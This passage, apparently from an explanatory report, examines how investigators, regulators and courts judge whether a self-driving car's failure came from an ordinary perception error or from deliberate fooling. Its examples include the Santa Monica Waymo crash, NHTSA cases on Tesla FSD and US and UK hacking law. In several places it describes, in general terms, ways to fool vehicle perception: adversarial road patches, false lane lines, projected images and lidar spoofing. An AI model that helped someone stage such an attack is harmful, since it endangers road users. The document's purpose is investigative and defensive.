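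The driver in the clip was probably correcting the turn, but the clip doesn't show what the software detected. Without the recorded sensor data, nobody can replay the drive, and only the manufacturer could say whether the command changed before it reached the steering. Even if the patch looks suspicious, the proper finding is that the cause is undetermined.

The investigator could learn more by returning to the site. Suppose a car with the same software alternates between runs over the exposed patch and runs with a plain mat covering it. The car drifts in 8 of 10 runs over the exposed patch and in none of the 10 over the mat. It also drifts at two ordinary repairs nearby. An ordinary error is then likely but not established, because the test only shows how the patch affects the test car. A human input or an intrusion could still have caused the original car to drift.

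### What an investigator may state

The following scale applies once the evidence points to the software rather than the driver. The report's conclusion should be no more certain than the weakest step it depends on. In case B, for example, the footage shows that someone placed the pattern but not what they intended, so the evidence supports "attack likely" at most. If an investigator can prove that someone tried to fool cars but not that the attempt caused this failure, the report should state the two findings separately.

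| Finding | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Error established | The records contain a wrong estimate that accounts for the movement. Replay reproduces it. Integrity checks find no tampering. The trigger has a documented innocent origin, or the same failure recurs at several places where nobody has interfered. |
| Error likely | The records or repeated road tests fit a known ordinary error, and a search finds no sign of an attack. Replay, fleet data or an integrity check is missing. |
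| Undetermined | The evidence fits both an error and an attack, or doesn't show what the software detected. A single clip without logs or further tests normally belongs here. |
| Attack likely | Replay or road tests link the failure to a particular object, signal or software change. That trigger shows signs of deliberate design or placement, and a search for innocent explanations has found none that fits. Proof of who did it or why is missing. |
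| Attack established | Replay, road tests or intact logs show that the trigger caused this failure. Direct evidence, such as footage or access logs, links a person to it. Separate evidence, such as messages, design files or a corroborated confession, shows that the person meant to make the car's perception or control go wrong. |

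## How regulators and crash investigators assess these failures

Official bodies rarely have to say whether a failure was an error or an attack, because most of them have other things to determine. In the hypothetical case of the car that veered toward a cyclist because someone had glued a printed sheet to the road, NHTSA would assess whether the car's reaction to such a sheet poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The NTSB would look for the probable cause and ways to prevent a repeat. The police would look for whoever glued down the sheet, and if the cyclist sued, a jury would decide who should pay.

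| Body | Question | Proof it needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Does the vehicle have a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk? | More likely than not, if the manufacturer fights the case in court | Order a recall, seek civil penalties |
| NTSB | What probably caused the crash? | No fixed legal standard | Recommend changes |
| Police and prosecutors | Did someone commit a crime? | Beyond reasonable doubt | Investigate and bring charges |
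| Civil courts | Who is liable for the harm? | Usually more likely than not | Award damages |

Investigators, prosecutors and juries can reach different findings about a crash without contradicting each other. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB criticised Uber's safety practices, but the local prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The test car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility even though the driver had his foot on the accelerator.

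Federal law also bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, so a jury may never learn what the agency considered the probable cause of a crash. Lawyers can still use the factual records that its investigators compile.

### From complaint to recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) handles the agency's defect cases. Anyone can send ODI a complaint or formally petition it to investigate. By law, the agency has 120 days to grant or deny a petition and must publish its reasons for a denial. Courts generally can't review a denial, as GAO, Congress's audit office, explained in 1990.

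The first full stage is a preliminary evaluation, in which ODI examines whether there may be a safety defect. If the evidence suggests that the problem is real and significant, ODI moves to an engineering analysis, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. NHTSA took 17 months to reach that stage in the case of FSD in poor visibility.

An engineering analysis can end with no action or with a recall. Manufacturers usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one. If a manufacturer refuses an order, the government has to prove the defect in federal court, where the judge considers the evidence afresh.

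A recall of driving software rarely requires anyone to return a car. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 of its automated driving systems because they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while the remedy was being developed, according to NHTSA's recall notice.

A closed investigation doesn't necessarily clear the software. Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA ended a 14-month investigation of 22 incidents, including 17 collisions, without further action. The agency gave Waymo's two earlier recalls as one reason.

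#### Three video links about school zones

A petition that reached NHTSA on 23 September 2026 alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supported the allegation with three links to video footage. On 9 October, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened the petition for review as DP26010, covering an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs.

NHTSA's opening document, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists four incident reports and no crashes or injuries. One report is a complaint from the agency's own database. The other three, labeled "Social Media Reports," are posted videos from the petition. The total is a count of reports received, and NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation has not yet confirmed what any of them shows.

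To support the allegation, a clip has to show the car's speed and a posted limit that applied at that moment. School limits often depend on the time of day or a flashing light, so a sign in the frame isn't enough. It should be easier to tell who was driving than in an FSD case, at least for a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel.

DP26010 is still a petition, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. The 120-day period for that decision ends on 21 January 2027. Opening a petition for review is an administrative step, so headlines that describe it as a defect investigation are exaggerated.

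#### Red lights and wrong lanes

The investigation of FSD and traffic laws, PE25012, drew on broader evidence. When NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025, the agency had 58 incident reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most concerned cars that ran red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic. The media reports that NHTSA cited were articles in MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes about test drives by named journalists, but the agency relied mainly on complaints and crash reports.

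Several of the failures happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since acted to fix it. NHTSA doesn't say whether the cause was the signal layout, a wrong map or something else, and it didn't need to know the cause to open the case.

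The complaints had risen to 62 by 3 December 2025, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The request required a timeline for every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. Tesla has to state what the software perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. These entries could show whether the software misread a signal or read it correctly but the planner ignored it.

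NHTSA is also examining whether FSD makes some moves too suddenly for an attentive driver to intervene in time. The investigation focuses on traffic signals and lanes, but the question applies directly to a swerve toward a cyclist.

Tesla's answer was due on 19 January 2026. PE25012 still appears to be a preliminary evaluation, with no public sign that it has been upgraded or closed.

### Whether NHTSA has to prove the cause

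NHTSA can seek a recall without knowing why a vehicle fails. Under the federal statute, a defect includes any defect in "performance, construction, a component, or material", and a car can perform badly for reasons no one can explain. In its Enforcement Guidance Bulletin 2016-02, NHTSA (2016) treats driving software and its updates as vehicle equipment, so the same rule covers them.

The rule comes from a case about wheels that broke on GM pickup trucks from the 1960s. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks with campers. The trial judge ruled that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever the cause. GM wanted to count only failures on trucks loaded within the weight limits in the owner's manual. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit rejected both positions in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975).

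The court held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes owner abuse that the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen. For a part that should last as long as the vehicle, the government can prove its case by counting failures, without showing their cause. The manufacturer can rebut this by proving that the failures came from abuse it could not reasonably have foreseen. GM had not had the chance to prove this at trial, so the court sent the case back.

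To count as "significant," the number of failures only has to be more than trivial, judged against factors such as how badly a failure could hurt someone. The government had sworn statements about 436 failures among 810,000 wheels, or roughly one wheel in 1,900.

#### The limits of counting failures

NHTSA's case could be weaker when the suspected failure is in driving software rather than a wheel. A broken wheel is plainly a failure, but when a car moves toward a cyclist, either the software failed or the driver may have turned the steering wheel, and nothing in the car has to be broken afterwards.

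The same court dealt with a similar difficulty over GM's X-cars, a family of 1980 models that allegedly skidded because their rear brakes locked too early. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that a non-trivial number of failures creates a presumption of a defect, which the manufacturer must rebut. But the failures must result from the defect, and other cars skid too. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the government, calling circumstantial evidence of this kind "starkly different" from a record full of broken parts.

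NHTSA would probably face the X-car problem if it had only clips and complaints about swerves. It would need logs showing that the software commanded the swerves, or a comparison showing that the cars swerve more often than similar ones. This may help explain why the agency asks Tesla for so much data even though the law doesn't require a root cause.

In the 2016 bulletin, NHTSA takes the position that if engineers know the root cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if the software has never failed on the road. For example, if an engineer can show that a certain road marking reliably makes a car steer into the next lane, NHTSA could call this a defect before anyone gets hurt.

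### Whether a weakness to attack can be a defect

NHTSA writes in its bulletin that vulnerabilities in automated safety technology are a safety-related defect when they pose an unreasonable risk. But the agency postponed its answers to comments on cybersecurity, saying only that the subject was within its authority. The bulletin gives NHTSA's own view of the law, which does not bind courts.

The best precedent is Fiat Chrysler's 2015 recall of about 1.4 million vehicles to update their software. In July of that year, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee through its mobile connection and cut its power while a Wired journalist was driving it on a highway. The recall came three days after Wired published the story.

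As far as Fiat Chrysler knew, no criminal had used the weakness to hurt anyone, so a demonstrated attack can be enough to prompt a recall. The recall doesn't settle the legal question, because the company said it had found no defect and was acting out of caution, and no court had to rule. The attack was also an intrusion into the car's network, which is easier to blame on the manufacturer than a patch placed on a public road.

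#### The manufacturer's defence

A manufacturer's best argument is that a stranger's crime is not a design flaw. If someone kills a driver by dropping a brick from a bridge, the car is not recalled for a defective windscreen. The law protects the public from risks that arise from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and the 1975 ruling covers failures in "normal operation". Driving over a trap built for the car is arguably not normal operation. The ruling also lists what a manufacturer must foresee, but the list covers only what owners do.

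The court ruled in 1975 that GM could not escape responsibility by pointing out that owners had ignored the manual, if it should have expected them to. The same reasoning extends to deliberate attacks. Researchers put stickers in front of a Tesla in 2019 and have published many attacks since, so a manufacturer would have trouble claiming that it could not have foreseen one. NHTSA's non-binding cybersecurity advice, updated in 2022, tells manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and spoofed lidar.

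An attack can be foreseeable without posing an unreasonable risk, so NHTSA would also have to predict future harm. Suppose people lay such patches 20 times a year, one in 200 causes a serious crash before someone removes it, and the affected cars stay in use for 15 years. That gives 20 × 1/200 × 15 = 1.5 serious crashes. In a 1977 case about carburettors that caught fire, the D.C. Circuit took a "commonsense" approach to what counts as unreasonable and found that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries could be too many from a clearly dangerous part. But GM had admitted that the carburettors were defective, so the government had an easier case than it would have with a patch.

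NHTSA's position is much stronger if harmless objects can trigger the same failure. The attack on Apollo with ordinary bins and benches, and the Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign, show weaknesses that can cause failures without an attacker. If a car follows a saboteur's patch and also follows a road crew's repairs, its response to the repairs alone could support a recall. The manufacturer's defence would then matter only for the crash the saboteur caused. NHTSA's position is more doubtful if only a carefully computed pattern can exploit the weakness, and no US court appears to have decided such a case.

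### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations, and their documents show how differently the two agencies approached the crash.

The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned onto 24th Street. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when it braked. It hit her with the front right of the car and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

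The NTSB gives no impact speed. Most news coverage uses the figure from Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. An impact at 6 mph has about an eighth of the energy of one at 17 mph. The near-immediate stop fits Waymo's account, but only the logs can confirm the impact speed or the moment of detection.

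The accounts differ on a detail that affects how much warning the car had. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the girl running from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB instead describes a queue at a stop sign. The NTSB's version is probably more accurate, because it had studied video from the car and a school camera, while NHTSA wrote its summary five days after the crash.

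#### The speed before the crash

The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was likely speeding moments earlier.

That is plausible but not certain. If the car braked at 7 m/s² from 17 mph to 6, it needed about 3.6 of the 40 feet (12.2 metres), which leaves 8.6 metres between the end of the slower zone and the start of braking. Speeding up from 15 to 17 mph at a gentle 2 m/s² takes only about 3.2 metres, so the car could have obeyed both limits. Checking whether it did would require a speed log covering the previous five seconds.

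#### What each agency can do

| | NHTSA | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the car show appropriate caution near a school, keep to the speed limits and respond properly after the impact? | What was the probable cause, and how can others prevent similar crashes? |
| Scope | An estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same driving system | One crash |
| Waymo's role | Must answer the agency's questions | Takes part as a party to the investigation, as do the local police |
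| Possible result | Recall or penalties | Recommendations that nobody has to follow |
| Last known status | Preliminary evaluation PE26001 | Preliminary findings of 3 March 2026, no probable cause yet |

NHTSA's question covers more than perception, because the software may have detected the girl at the first possible moment and still driven too fast for a street full of children and parked cars. A careful human driver might have slowed to 10 mph before anyone appeared. Nothing in either agency's documents suggests that someone fooled the car, and the girl being hidden from view is enough to explain why it detected her late.

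NHTSA asked Waymo for video from 30 seconds before impact, renderings of the planned path and the girl's predicted movement, and an explanation of the car's decisions. It also asked how Waymo's cars recognise children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply shows most of these questions without the answers, so outsiders can't follow the inquiry much further. NHTSA can still read confidential answers, because companies must give it a full version along with the redacted one.

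The two agencies may investigate other crashes in parallel too. Engadget reports that NHTSA is also looking into the crash in Katy, Texas, although the NTSB has already found that the driver overrode FSD. The NTSB can answer much of its question about that crash from the pedal data, but NHTSA could still ask whether the car should accept a full press of the accelerator on a residential street.

News reports can misname the system involved in a crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls the feature in the Katy crash Autopilot, whereas the NTSB identifies it as FSD (Supervised). Counts of official findings about one system should therefore use the name in the agency's own document.

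### How engineering standards divide the problem

Manufacturers use separate standards for accidents and attacks, and a suspected fooling case falls awkwardly between them.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers call this the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. A camera that works as designed but loses a pedestrian in low sun is a typical SOTIF problem. Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as glare or an unusual road marking, and test whether each leads to dangerous behaviour. They also try to find conditions nobody has thought of. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip.

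ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which are covered by ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Under the 2021 standard, engineers list what an attacker might target, trace the possible routes of attack, and rate how feasible each attack is and how much harm it could do. They then decide whether to remove, reduce or accept the risk.

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in countries that apply it, including those of the EU. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, detect attacks on its vehicles, keep enough data to analyse them, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The US does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so Tesla and Waymo have no equivalent duty there.

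The cybersecurity rules in Regulation 155 are better read as covering an adversarial patch on the road, even though the patch touches no electronic part of the car. The regulation's annex of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. An adversarial patch does the same to a camera from further away.

Investigators don't know at first whether the trigger was accidental or deliberate. It makes sense to start with a safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) case, because the first job is to find the triggering condition and stop the car from reacting to it. The cybersecurity team should preserve the network logs from the first day and join as soon as there is any sign of intent or tampering. The logs may be lost if each team waits for the other to rule itself out. The same repair can work either way, since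 a neural network that no longer follows a false lane line won't follow one planted by a saboteur.

### Europe and the UK

In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA intervenes afterwards. European authorities approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, so much of the argument about evidence happens earlier.

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver stays responsible, which makes it the main rule for FSD (Supervised). Among other things, the system must check that the driver is paying attention, and the manufacturer must monitor the system after approval and report serious safety problems. For functions that the ordinary rules don't allow, Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets one country grant a provisional exemption if the manufacturer shows at least equivalent safety. Other EU countries can accept the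 exemption or wait for an EU-wide decision.

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) in April 2026. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the RDW sealed its safety review as commercially secret at Tesla's request. In early September, Popa expected an EU-wide vote in October.

The Belgian group Johanna.be published its tests in the weeks before the expected vote. It found that FSD often drove too fast in 30 km/h zones. Other governments could check this evidence themselves, whereas they could not use the sealed review in public. Because the review is sealed, outsiders also can't tell whether the RDW tried altered signs or false lane lines. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to manage such risks, but a certificate doesn't prove that anyone ran a particular test.

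In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for statutory inspectors who will investigate incidents involving authorised automated vehicles. Like the NTSB, they will look for ways to reduce risk and will not assign blame or liability. They will be able to enter premises and demand evidence, which should help when the manufacturer holds the logs.

The inspectors' remit has a gap that affects cyclists. A Level 2 car isn't an authorised automated vehicle, so the police, rather than the inspectors, would normally investigate a crash caused by FSD (Supervised). The government has planned for the Act to be fully working in the second half of 2027.

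### Whether tricking a sensor counts as hacking

Breaking into a car's computer is hacking in almost any legal system. Tricking its camera from outside is much less certain.

The main US law here is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Most of its offences require someone to access a computer without permission, and a person who paints a line on a road does not access one. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared the test for access to a gate that is either up or down. A car's camera has no such gate because it takes in light from whatever is in front of it.

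A different part of the law makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information, code or a command and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity of a system or its data. Prosecutors could argue that laser pulses aimed at a lidar are transmitted information that corrupts its data. The argument is weaker for a projected image of a pedestrian, and weaker still for a sticker. A judge would probably hesitate to rule that showing a camera a misleading image is enough, because the law might then also cover someone who wears a patterned shirt to avoid facial recognition.

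The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader, covering any unauthorised act "in relation to a computer" by someone who intends to impair how it works or is reckless about doing so. A patch designed to fool a car arguably fits that wording, though a court would have to confirm that reading too.

| Method | US hacking law | Other laws that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the car's network | Applies clearly | Assault or homicide laws if someone is hurt |
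| Laser pulses or radio signals | Arguable | Federal ban on jamming, for radio |
| Projected image | Doubtful | Reckless endangerment |
| Sticker, paint or altered sign | Unlikely | Vandalism, interference with traffic signs, reckless endangerment |

This uncertainty matters less because prosecutors rarely need a hacking charge. Someone who tries to make a car hit a cyclist may be guilty of assault or attempted murder, whatever the tool. In England and Wales, it is also a crime to intentionally put something on a road without lawful authority or reasonable cause if the danger would be obvious to any reasonable person. That offence fits a false lane line well, and prosecutors don't have to prove how the car's software responded to it.

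For the gravest charges, prosecutors do have to prove intent, and they will rarely find that proof in the car.

### Official silence about attacks

No official report on the cases above appears to describe a test that ruled out adversarial input. The public files on DP26010, PE25012 and the Santa Monica crash don't mention the possibility, and neither do NHTSA's published findings on FSD in poor visibility. The NTSB's data on the Tempe crash point to design faults, but its report doesn't say that a search for an attack led to that finding.

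The agencies seldom need to know whether a failure was a perception error or deliberate fooling. NHTSA can establish a defect from a record of failures, and in PE25012 it asks what the software perceived and whether the driver had time to act. It also asks Tesla for all tests related to the alleged defect and any causes Tesla has found, so Tesla would have to disclose a test for tampering if it had run one. Tesla would also have a strong motive to mention an attacker.

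An exclusion could also be in material the public can't read. Land Line found 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation, nearly all of them either fully redacted or Tesla's requests for redaction.

Officials' silence about an attack should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether one happened. Suppose they would notice and mention 5% of attacks and would never report one by mistake. By Bayes' rule, as used earlier, their silence then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95, which moves starting odds of 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 10,500. If they had instead run a test that catches 90% of attacks and found nothing, the factor would be 0.1 and the odds would be 1 to 100,000.

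A lawyer who writes that "NHTSA found no evidence of an attack" claims more than the file supports if NHTSA never looked for any. Saying that officials have left the possibility open is equally misleading when investigators can already explain the failure from the logs, as they can for Tempe. An investigator who needs an answer should ask the agency whether anyone examined the scene for a trigger, compared the raw frames or checked the software against the manufacturer's release.
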